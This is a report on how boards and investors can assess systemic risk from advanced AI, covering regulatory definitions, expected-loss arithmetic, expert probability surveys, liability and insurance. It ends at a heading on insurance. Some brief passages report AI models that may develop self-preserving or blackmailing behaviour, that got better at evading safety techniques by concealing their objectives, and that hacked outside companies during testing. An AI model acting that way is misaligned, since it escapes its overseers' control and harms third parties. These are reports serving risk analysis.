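# Prudent business strategy toward advanced AI, and how boards and investors can assess systemic AI risk

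## What systemic AI risk is and who bears it

Systemic AI risk is the possibility that harm from artificial intelligence spreads across firms, markets or society, so that investors cannot avoid it by diversifying. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general AI models, have the most direct influence over this risk. A developer earns money by releasing better models before its rivals do. If one of its models contributed to a disaster, the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and other people would bear the remaining losses.

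Strategic prudence means accepting a known setback now, such as delay or lost sales, to lower the chance of a very large loss later, including a loss to outsiders. No settled doctrine goes by that name. Research on investors' role is recent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), which grew out of roundtables with 62 institutional investors, started from the observation that people working on AI governance had given investors little attention.

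### Three uses of "systemic risk"

Lawmakers, financial supervisors and investors all speak of systemic risk from AI, and they mean different things by it.

In the EU AI Act, the term "systemic risk" applies to individual general-purpose models. *Article 51* governs which models receive this label, which brings stricter duties for the provider. The risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale to businesses and people further down the supply chain. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

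One systemic risk is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU AI Act, covers that danger under weapons of mass destruction and names three others that providers must consider: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. The boundary of the category is unclear. The chapter's chairs wrote that they drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it. A board therefore learns little about the size of a danger from its model's systemic-risk label.

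Financial supervisors use an older sense of systemic risk, in which the failure of one institution or service brings down others. The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system, described how AI could set off such a failure. Advanced models are likely to find many more flaws in widely used software than human researchers did. They can also turn a flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, where experts needed days or weeks. Software makers have usually had about 90 days to repair a flaw before it is made public. A bank with many urgent repairs to make may have to choose between leaving its systems exposed and installing patches without proper testing, which can cause an outage. Because banks share suppliers and software, several could fail at the same time, and the public could lose confidence in the financial system. The Board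 expects the same models to help defenders, but it thinks attackers will gain an advantage first.

The faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 followed the same pattern, although AI was not the cause. Many firms stopped working at the same time because they relied on one supplier. Canadian regulators used the outage as a case study and put the losses at about $5.4 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

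For a large investor, systemic risk is the risk that remains after diversification. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Makinde and Lee) separates idiosyncratic risks, which affect individual assets, from systemic ones, which affect assets across sectors or regions. A lawsuit against one AI company is idiosyncratic, while job losses large enough to weaken consumer spending everywhere would be systemic. *How to Responsibly Address AI in Your Portfolio* (Torrico) applies the idea to the "universal owner", an investor such as a large pension fund that holds a slice of the whole market. Such an investor can sell its shares in an AI developer, but it still holds shares in the shops, banks and manufacturers that a disaster would hurt.

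An event can be systemic in one of these senses but not in another. A crash in AI share prices could damage banks and pension funds without any model doing anything dangerous. A biological attack planned with a model's help would fall under the AI Act's definition even if banks were unaffected. The 2024 outage stopped firms around the world, but its $5.4 billion loss is tiny relative to a global portfolio.

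### Rare losses, outside losses and the main kinds of harm

A tail risk is an unlikely event that would cause a far larger loss than usual. The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a graph of possible outcomes. A company can carry a tail risk for years without a loss, and until a loss occurs its accounts look just like those of a safer company.

An externality is a cost of a company's decision that falls on people outside the company. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The tail risk from advanced AI is also partly an externality. Shareholders in a limited company can normally lose no more than they invested, so once a disaster has bankrupted the developer, other people bear any further damage. Even a developer that estimated its tail risk perfectly would therefore have a financial reason to spend too little on reducing it.

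The harms fall into a few main kinds, which overlap. The plainest is misuse, such as when a person uses a model to attack a computer network or build a weapon. A system may also do something its operator did not ask for or had forbidden. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of this second kind of harm in the filing for its initial public offering (IPO). The company wrote that future versions of its Claude models could develop self-preserving or manipulative behavior, and it also listed existential risks. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, partly so that shareholders cannot later say they were not told, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the outcome is.

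Dependence on a few suppliers can cause harm even without an attacker or a misbehaving model. In a report on AI in finance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that generative AI relies on a few suppliers of specialized chips, cloud computing and pretrained models, and that users are vulnerable where they have few alternatives.

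AI can disrupt the economy even when it works as intended. Early in 2026 the value of software companies fell sharply because investors feared that AI would take over those companies' business, as Duncan Weldon recalls in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). Financial concentration is the opposite worry, that so much money now depends on AI's success that a disappointment would hurt the whole economy. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to G20 finance ministers that investors' growing use of borrowed money could amplify a fall in highly valued, AI-heavy markets (FSB, 2026).

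### Who gains from speed and who loses in a disaster

A developer's board of directors oversees its managers. Shareholders own the company, and lenders finance it with debt. Insurers charge a premium to cover some of the losses that the developer or its customers might suffer. A business customer is a company that uses a developer's models in its own work or products, such as a bank that uses one to answer customers' questions. The public includes people who have never used AI.

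| Party | Gain from speed | Loss in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sales, customers and capital that might have gone to a rival | Everything it owns, but no more than that |
| Board | Credit for growth, and often a rise in the value of directors' own shares | Position and reputation; sometimes a lawsuit |
| Shareholder in the developer | A higher share price | The money invested |
| Diversified owner | A higher price for one holding among thousands | That holding, plus falls across the rest of the portfolio |
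| Lender | Interest at the agreed rate, however well the developer does | Whatever part of the loan the developer cannot repay |
| Insurer | Premiums from a growing market | Claims up to the policy limits, perhaps from many clients at once |
| Business customer | Better or cheaper tools sooner | Outages, stolen data and claims from its own customers |
| Public | Useful products, medical advances, economic growth | Health, jobs, savings or lives, with no upper limit and possibly no compensation |

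Lenders and shareholders can both lose their money in a disaster, but only shareholders profit without limit if the developer wins the race, so lenders have more reason to favor caution. The public could be harmed by AI but could also benefit from it. Torrico cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that wide adoption of AI could raise annual world output by 7% over ten years, and a delay would postpone some of that gain. But the people who gain are often not the people at risk. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the investor network PRI (Principles for Responsible Investment), point out that wealth from AI collects where the computing power is, while risks such as lost jobs are global. The United States and China hold 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

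### The position in late 2026

Stock-market investors now own shares in several leading AI developers, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", Associated Press, November 2026). OpenAI is still private and expects to list in the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, EconoTimes, 2026). Savers who never chose an AI stock also have a stake, because seven AI-heavy companies make up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index (Caldecott, *What do investors believe about AI?*, 2026). Weldon wrote for the Clark Center Forum that the largest cloud companies were on course to invest around $800 billion in 2026, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment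 would reach 1.8% of US economic output that year and 2.8% in 2028. Models from several developers also entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic described its own cases in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), and CNN reported one involving a Meta model in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026).

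### How strategic prudence differs from compliance and error control

Compliance means meeting duties already set by law or contract. A developer can meet all of them and still release a model that its own staff consider dangerous. Under the European code, each company that signs writes its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable. The developer needs prudence to decide how strict those criteria should be, and stricter ones may delay a launch.

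Routine AI errors, such as a misread invoice or an invented refund policy, cause small losses often enough for a company to count them, predict next year's cost and set a testing budget. No company can do this for a loss that has not yet happened and that it might not survive. Directors have to rely on scenarios and judgment instead, and pay for protection that will look unnecessary in most years. That protection still has to reduce the risk. For example, a developer that delays a model for three months gives up sales to make it safer if it uses the time to repair a known weakness, but may lose those sales for no benefit if it changes nothing.

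Some leaders of AI companies have called for caution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations in September 2026 that the industry should not take on too much technological risk merely because the benefits seem too important to delay, according to AFP's *At UN, OpenAI's Altman calls 'for extreme care' in AI* (2026). The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had earlier called on AI companies to slow down, and that Altman and Musk later backed him.

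Such statements are easy to make. A decision that involves a sacrifice is better evidence, though outsiders can still struggle to identify the motive. Altman ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026 and gave OpenAI's safety work as the reason (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). This looks like strategic prudence, since a listing brings in capital, but OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. By December, according to EconoTimes, it had cut the sum it hoped to raise privately from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

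### Doubts about governing by extreme scenarios

Plenty of investors give the worst scenarios no weight. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked the S&P analyst Naveen Sarma whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and the answer was "No". One reason is that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, so any figure in a valuation would be close to a guess. Another is that no choice of shares would protect an investor against the end of civilization. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, told Peck that operational and security failures were a far greater worry, and named the CrowdStrike update as the realistic model for how an AI failure would hit a portfolio. A director could add that work on a scenario nobody can estimate takes time from security problems the company already knows about.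 Developers' motives also attract some suspicion, and Weldon remarks that cynics can see why a developer would talk up the power of its technology shortly before selling shares.

The argument about hedging is sound for a person who picks shares, but weaker for a developer's directors. They cannot hedge against the worst case either, but they can delay a release or pay for more testing, and so may change how likely that case is. Many possible losses also fall between a bad software update and human extinction. For example, investors would survive the simultaneous attacks on banks that the European Systemic Risk Board describes, but they would lose a good deal of money.

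Calm among investors is weak evidence that the risk is small. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and supposes that most people would hold off on using it. Some AI researchers give comparable odds for their own field, but their estimates haven't provoked a similar reaction. Wiggins's explanation is that people judge risks largely by the emotion they stir and respond most to vivid dangers. The essay deliberately leaves aside whether the researchers' estimates are reasonable, so it explains why people might underreact to AI risk but doesn't show that they do.

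Other investors are more worried than the people Peck interviewed. At a PRI event in London, 66% of those polled thought AI had at least as much downside potential over the next five years as climate change, though attendees of a responsible-investment event are hardly typical of the market. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams describe an "evidence dilemma" in which the harm has usually happened by the time good evidence of a risk exists. Caldecott finds seven broad outlooks in the debate, each of which puts a different danger first. One group fears a catastrophe caused by the most capable models, and another fears moving too slowly and losing the benefits. A third worries that investment far exceeds returns, and its members might want a developer to spend less even if they thought its models were perfectly safe.

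## Estimating a rare and very large loss

A company can estimate the possible loss in steps, even without past AI catastrophes to count. Analysts write a few specific scenarios and identify the balance sheets each one would damage. They ask several experts separately for a range of probabilities, then repeat the calculation with high and low values to see whether the decision changes. Then they run a reverse stress test, which starts from the ruin of the company or fund and works back to events that could cause it.

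To be specific enough to estimate, a scenario needs a cause, a size and a deadline. "AI goes wrong" is too vague, but a bank supervisor, a security engineer and an economist could each help estimate the probability that "within three years, someone uses our model to shut down payment systems in several large economies for a month". Analysts can also split such a scenario into stages. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer releases a model capable of the attack, a 50% chance that somebody then tries it, and a 20% chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards. The probability of the whole scenario is the product of the three, or 2%. Splitting the scenario helps analysts see which estimate deserves more research, but their answer will be too low if one weakness makes several stages more likely at once and they treat the stages as independent.

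### From a scenario to a loss

In this invented example, a developer is worth $500 billion. An accident with one of its models has a 2% chance of happening within three years and would do $10 trillion of damage, roughly a twelfth of a year's world output. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage, so for society it is 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion. The developer cannot pay out more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion. Outsiders bear the rest, which is at least $190 billion.

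A diversified fund with $100 billion of investments holds $0.5 billion of the developer's shares. If the accident has a 2% probability and would make those shares worthless, the fund's expected loss on them is $10 million. If the accident would also reduce the value of the rest of the portfolio by 10%, or nearly $10 billion, the expected loss on the rest is about $200 million. If the fund sold its shares in the developer, it would still carry about 95% of the total expected loss.

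The expected loss of $210 million is an average of the possible outcomes, but the fund will actually lose either nothing or about $10.5 billion. Its trustees need both figures, since a fund that could easily absorb a $210 million loss might be unable to pay pensions after losing $10.5 billion.

Changing the probability gives these results:

| Chance over three years | Society's expected loss | Developer's, at most | Fund's, on its stake | Fund's, on the rest |
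|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 million | $20 million |
| 2% | $200 billion | $10 billion | $10 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $50 million | $1 billion |

Society's expected loss is 20 times the developer's in every row, so an investor can judge whether the developer has enough financial reason to be careful without first settling the probability. The ratio does depend on the size of the accident. At $50 trillion of damage and a 2% chance, society's expected loss rises to $1 trillion while the developer's stays at $10 billion.

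### Why past losses mislead

A clean safety record is weak evidence about rare events. At a constant rate, a 2% chance of an accident over three years is about 0.7% a year, and a developer with that risk has a 93% chance of going ten years without one. Ten clean years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 26%. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers replace their models several times a year, which can change the risk.

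Records of smaller losses can mislead too. In many fields, such as earthquakes and wars, a few events do most of the damage. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest loss that counts, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. The lower α is, the heavier the tail. For α above 1, the mean loss is αm/(α−1):

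- at α = 1.5, the mean is 1.5m/0.5 = 3m
- at α = 1.1, the mean is 1.1m/0.1 = 11m

A company would struggle to tell from experience which of these two cases it faces. The median loss, which half of all losses exceed, is 1.6m in the first case and 1.9m in the second, so a typical bad year looks much the same. The difference comes from rare, very large losses. At α = 1.1, half of the mean comes from losses more than 1,000 times the minimum, and only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. A company with 100 recorded losses has a 95% chance of having none that large, in which case its historical average will be far too low.

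Estimating α from the data doesn't solve the problem, because with 20 recorded losses and a true α of 1.5, estimates will commonly fall between about 0.8 and 2.2. At 1 or below, the formula no longer applies and the mean is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling because the amount that can be destroyed is finite, but the mean then depends on where the analyst sets that ceiling. At α = 1.1, a ceiling of 1,000 times the minimum loss cuts the mean from 11m to about 6m.

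If losses from very large software failures followed a Pareto distribution, with the $5.4 billion CrowdStrike outage as the smallest, the average loss would be $16 billion at a tail exponent (α) of 1.5 and $59 billion at 1.1. Nobody has shown that losses from AI follow a Pareto distribution, and there are too few of them to check. The calculation is a reason to distrust an average taken from a short record, but it cannot supply a better estimate.

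### How far experts disagree

With no record of such losses, companies have to rely on expert judgment. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the means were above 10%.

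Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, are much less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the specialists. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, their median was about 2%, compared with about 12% for the specialists. The gap hardly closed even though participants spent months exchanging arguments.

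*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Amodei knows the technology well, but like other developers, he may be talking up his product.

These figures cover different periods, so an analyst has to convert them before comparing them with the 2% in the running example. The conversions in the table are based on the assumption that the risk is the same every year. The periods in the last two rows are also assumptions.

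| Estimate of extinction or a similar outcome | Period | Equivalent chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 2022 to 2100 | 0.015% |
| Specialists in the same tournament, 3% | 2022 to 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers, 5% to 10% | A century | 0.15% to 0.3% |
| Amodei, 10% to 25% | 20 years | 1.6% to 4.2% |

The highest figure is almost 300 times the lowest. Part of that gap comes from the assumed time periods. If Amodei's range covered a century, it would be 0.3% to 0.9% over three years.

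None of these people were estimating the chance of a $10 trillion accident. But extinction would be a loss of at least that size, so anyone who gives it a 1% chance must give at least a 1% chance to damage of $10 trillion or more over the same period. The tournament's figures suggest that the lesser catastrophe is several times as likely as extinction. A board can therefore treat estimates of extinction as closer to a minimum than to a best guess for the chance of a loss this large.

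It is hard to know which group to trust. AI researchers understand the systems but have no particular skill in forecasting, and people who worry about a risk may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and their accuracy may not carry over to a unique event decades away. In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and the superforecasters were further off. More evidence may not settle the matter. Nolan reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

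A board that commissions its own estimates should give every expert the same written scenario and deadline, and collect the answers before anyone discusses them. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure with reasons, then reads the others' reasons and may revise. How the board combines the answers can matter as much as which experts it chooses. If three experts answer 0.1%, 2% and 10%, the ordinary average is 4%, the median is 2% and the geometric mean is 1.3%. In the running example, society's expected loss is about $126 billion using the geometric mean and $403 billion using the ordinary average. The board should use the ordinary average to calculate an expected loss if it thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. It should also keep the separate answers, because the 4% average hides how little danger one of the experts sees.

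### What a small probability can justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has used standard economic models to ask what society should do about such probabilities. *The AI Dilemma* (2024) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. As Jones later summarized the result, fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Extra income matters less and less to people who are already rich, while a longer life keeps its value, so a cure for cancer can offset a risk of death that more consumption can't. The model compares using AI with forgoing it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety and allows the economy to grow without AI. These changes weaken the case for accepting high risks.

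The 2025 paper assumes that AI will be developed and examines how much society should spend on making it safer. US agencies value an average American's life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people faced a death rate of about 0.3% and cut back their activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of US output.

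How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, Jones's condition for the best choice is

s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% increase in spending. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

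The full model gives larger numbers. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year of national output would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. None of these figures includes any value for future generations.

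Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of runs. In 33% of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, lowering the assumed risk to 0.1% is enough to make the best level zero.

So the conclusion depends heavily on the effectiveness of safety spending, for which there is even less evidence than for the risk itself. The model also describes a whole society deciding for itself. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise address governments when they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes. A developer that counted only its own losses would get a far lower figure, and Jones notes that the actions of AI companies have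 "huge externalities". A board can still learn from the model that an estimate of the danger is not much use for setting a budget without an estimate of how far the budget would reduce it.

### What market prices reveal

Investors bet large sums on the future, so their prices might contain a better estimate than any survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test in 2023 using real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push rates up. In a standard model the real rate is roughly

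r = ρ + θg + p

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and p is the annual chance of extinction. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next few decades.

The test is much better at detecting expectations of rapid growth than moderate expectations of disaster. With θ at 2, the value Jones uses, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% adds six percentage points to the real rate, while a 10% chance of extinction over 20 years adds only half a point. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines shorter-term movements and finds that long-term bond yields fell after major model releases. Yields should have risen if the releases had convinced traders that explosive growth or extinction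 was closer.

Yields have since risen, but that is not good evidence that investors have changed their minds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and attributes the rise mainly to energy prices, growth and worries about public finances. It adds that AI investment may also be raising real rates, because building data centers uses so much capital.

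Share prices are even less informative about a catastrophe. In the running example, a perfectly informed market would take $10 billion, or 2%, off the developer's value for the risk of the accident. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November, and nobody could find the developer's discount amid swings that large. Shareholders also have no reason to price damage that the company will never pay for.

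### Measuring a portfolio's exposure to AI

A fund can measure its financial exposure to AI more accurately than it can estimate the chance of an accident. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, up from a quarter in 2022, and the S&P 500 makes up about half of the value of the world's shares. A fund that tracks the world market therefore has about a quarter of its share portfolio in American-listed AI companies, before counting chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. The proportion depends on which companies are counted, and Caldecott's figure of a fifth of the MSCI World index covers just seven.

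Bond funds used to offer investors some escape from AI exposure. The five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which build most of the large data centers, accounted for only 3% of investment-grade dollar bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of those issued in 2026 by early May. The Bank of England also found that AI companies issued 41% of new riskier US bonds, excluding those that replaced old debt.

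Later counts are hard to compare because they cover different groups. At the start of October, Dina (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that the Bank had flagged about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year. According to Morningstar, the Bank expected in November that the hyperscalers alone would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all issuance by investment-grade companies. UAO Research (2026), a newsletter for large investors, cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI-linked borrowers are heading toward 14% of the US investment-grade index.

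The borrowing pays for construction that has barely begun. Analysts' average forecast of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2028 rose from under $600 billion in December 2025 to over $1 trillion by summer 2026. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects US spending on data centers and related infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of national output a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Morningstar reports the Bank's estimate that the hyperscalers already have over $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as long leases and guarantees that they must honor but do not record as debt.

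Many of these companies also finance one another. A chipmaker may invest in an AI developer that then spends the money on its chips. According to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer, so a fund that holds both companies and treats them as separate risks has too little protection.

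The SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that none of the leading builders of data centers has disclosed how much revenue its AI products earn, so funds also have difficulty judging whether the spending can pay for itself. Some investors are building their own measures. *Navigating AI* (2026), from Railpen, which manages Britain's railway pensions, offers a tool for comparing companies' exposure to AI with the quality of their governance.

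### Stress scenarios and working back from ruin

Financial authorities have become more worried during 2026. In April, the IMF (2026) expected a slowdown in AI investment to have only a modest effect on financial stability. By October, Vamvakidis and Wu had listed an AI-driven market correction among the three main risks. They also reported that in the IMF's severe scenario, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their capital requirements, up from 18% a year earlier. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that several weaknesses could strike together.

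A fund can base its calculations on scenarios like the one Bank of England staff published in July. In that scenario, investors lose faith in AI's profits, US shares fall 45% over six quarters, and companies pay an extra 3.5 percentage points to borrow. UK output falls by 2.2%, about half of it because of the higher cost of credit. The Bank judged that British banks could withstand the scenario.

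凤凰网 reports on an IMF scenario in which the AI boom turns to bust and global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast. It also noted that loss of control of an advanced AI system, or a devastating cyberattack using one, could shake confidence in AI. A serious accident and a market crash could therefore happen together, and a fund that estimates them separately may underestimate both.

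Suppose the $100 billion fund holds $60 billion of shares in proportion to the world market and $10 billion of corporate bonds. About $30 billion of the shares are American, so a 45% fall in their price costs the fund $13.5 billion. The bonds' percentage loss is roughly the rise in yield multiplied by their duration, a measure of how sensitive their price is to interest rates. With a duration of seven years, a rise of 3.5 points reduces their value by about 24.5%, or $2.5 billion. The total loss is $16 billion, even though no model has done anything dangerous, and is well above the $10.5 billion that the fund loses in the running example.

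A reverse stress test starts with a failure and works back to what could cause it. Suppose the fund could not meet its obligations after losing 25% of its value. It loses 16% in the Bank's scenario, and a 30% fall in its $30 billion of non-American shares would add a further $9 billion loss, bringing the total to 25%. The trustees can then ask what might cause both losses at once, such as a collapse in orders for Asian chips or an AI-assisted attack on the payment system. They might respond by holding more cash or fewer risky bonds, without having to agree on how likely either event is.

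Damage of $500 billion, a twentieth of the accident in the example, would equal the developer's entire market value. The developer would probably fail well before that, because market value is not cash it can use to pay claims, and after a serious accident customers may leave and lenders may refuse new loans just as the claims arrive. Its board should therefore spend less time on how bad the worst case might be and more on the smallest accident that would bankrupt the company, which is also more likely.

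### The objection that the numbers are invented

The 2% in the running example is made up, and a skeptical director could say much the same of any probability in a real board paper. Surveys collect opinions about the probability but don't measure it. A precise-looking figure can also do harm, because managers who want to launch a product can choose an expert who will give a low one.

The usual reply is that a company which leaves the accident out of its calculations has in effect estimated the risk at zero. None of the median estimates above support that, not even the superforecasters'. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York acknowledged huge uncertainty about the model's inputs but praised Jones for attempting the question, and advised economists not to abandon important problems for lack of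 data.

This reply shows that zero is a poor guess, but not that 2% is a good one. It could also justify almost anything, since even a very improbable catastrophe will outweigh any cost if it is imagined to be large enough. Analysts can guard against that by requiring a specific account of how the loss would happen. They can guard against estimates made to fit a preferred decision by recording each expert's range, with a name and a date, before managers say what they want to do.

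The board can often also ask how likely the accident would have to be for a precaution to be worth its price. Suppose a testing program costs $1 billion and would halve the risk in the running example. The program is worth the money to society if the three-year probability of the accident is above 0.02%, and to the developer, counting only its own losses, if it is above 0.4%. Nearly all the estimates in the table of expert opinion are above society's threshold. Only Amodei's is above the developer's threshold, and the lower end of his range falls below it if the range covers a century.

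## Who would pay: insurance and legal liability

The developer in the running example could pay at most $500 billion of the $10 trillion of damage, so outsiders would bear at least 95% of the loss. A company that cannot pay for the harm it may cause has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Insurance and lawsuits, the usual ways to make a company pay, do not come close to covering a loss of this size, although both can affect how carefully a developer behaves.

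### The judgment-proof problem

Economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) describes an electric utility with $100 million of assets that could build a nuclear plant. An accident might cost billions, but the utility would treat it as a $100 million loss because it has no more to lose. It might therefore build a plant that is not worth the danger and spend too little on safety.

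In a simple version of Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and the damage is L. The best x for society is the one that minimizes

x + p(x) × L

A company with assets of A, where A is less than L, minimizes x + p(x) × A instead. Suppose that every $1 billion spent on safety in the running example halves the remaining risk, starting from 2%. The two calculations then give these results:

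| | Cheapest for the developer | Cheapest for society |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | $2.8 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Remaining chance of the accident | 0.29% | 0.014% |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $27 billion | $1.4 billion |

The developer saves $4.3 billion and leaves 20 times as much risk.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes proper care isn't liable. But even if a court accepted spending of $7.1 billion as proper care, the developer would save money by spending only $2.8 billion and facing $1.4 billion of expected liability, a total of $4.2 billion.

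A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never otherwise bear. For the developer, the share would be 95%.

Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, is a small, real example of a defendant short of money. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, the same month it completed settlements with several families who had sued over harm to their children, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. It had more than $50 million of debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for its assets, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports. The company blamed both high costs and possible legal liabilities. Anyone with an unpaid claim now has to compete with its other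 creditors.

The model considers only financial motives, but executives may also fear prison, disgrace or the disaster itself. The problem also disappears for smaller accidents, since a $500 billion company would pay the full cost of a $5 billion accident and so has a strong financial reason to prevent it.

### Why AI is hard to insure

To set a premium, an insurer starts with expected claims and adds its expenses and the cost of holding enough capital to survive a bad year. Car insurers can do this well because they have millions of past claims, and one driver's crash rarely causes another's. Insurers of AI have few past claims, and AI models change faster than new claims arrive.

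The bigger difficulty for insurers is that customers who share a model can all have losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million AI loss. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, total claims will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If every customer uses the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. To survive that year, it needs about $10 billion of capital. If investors want an 8% return, that capital costs $800 million a year, eight times the expected claims.

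Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could afford to pay one company $400 million or $500 million, but not to cover a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

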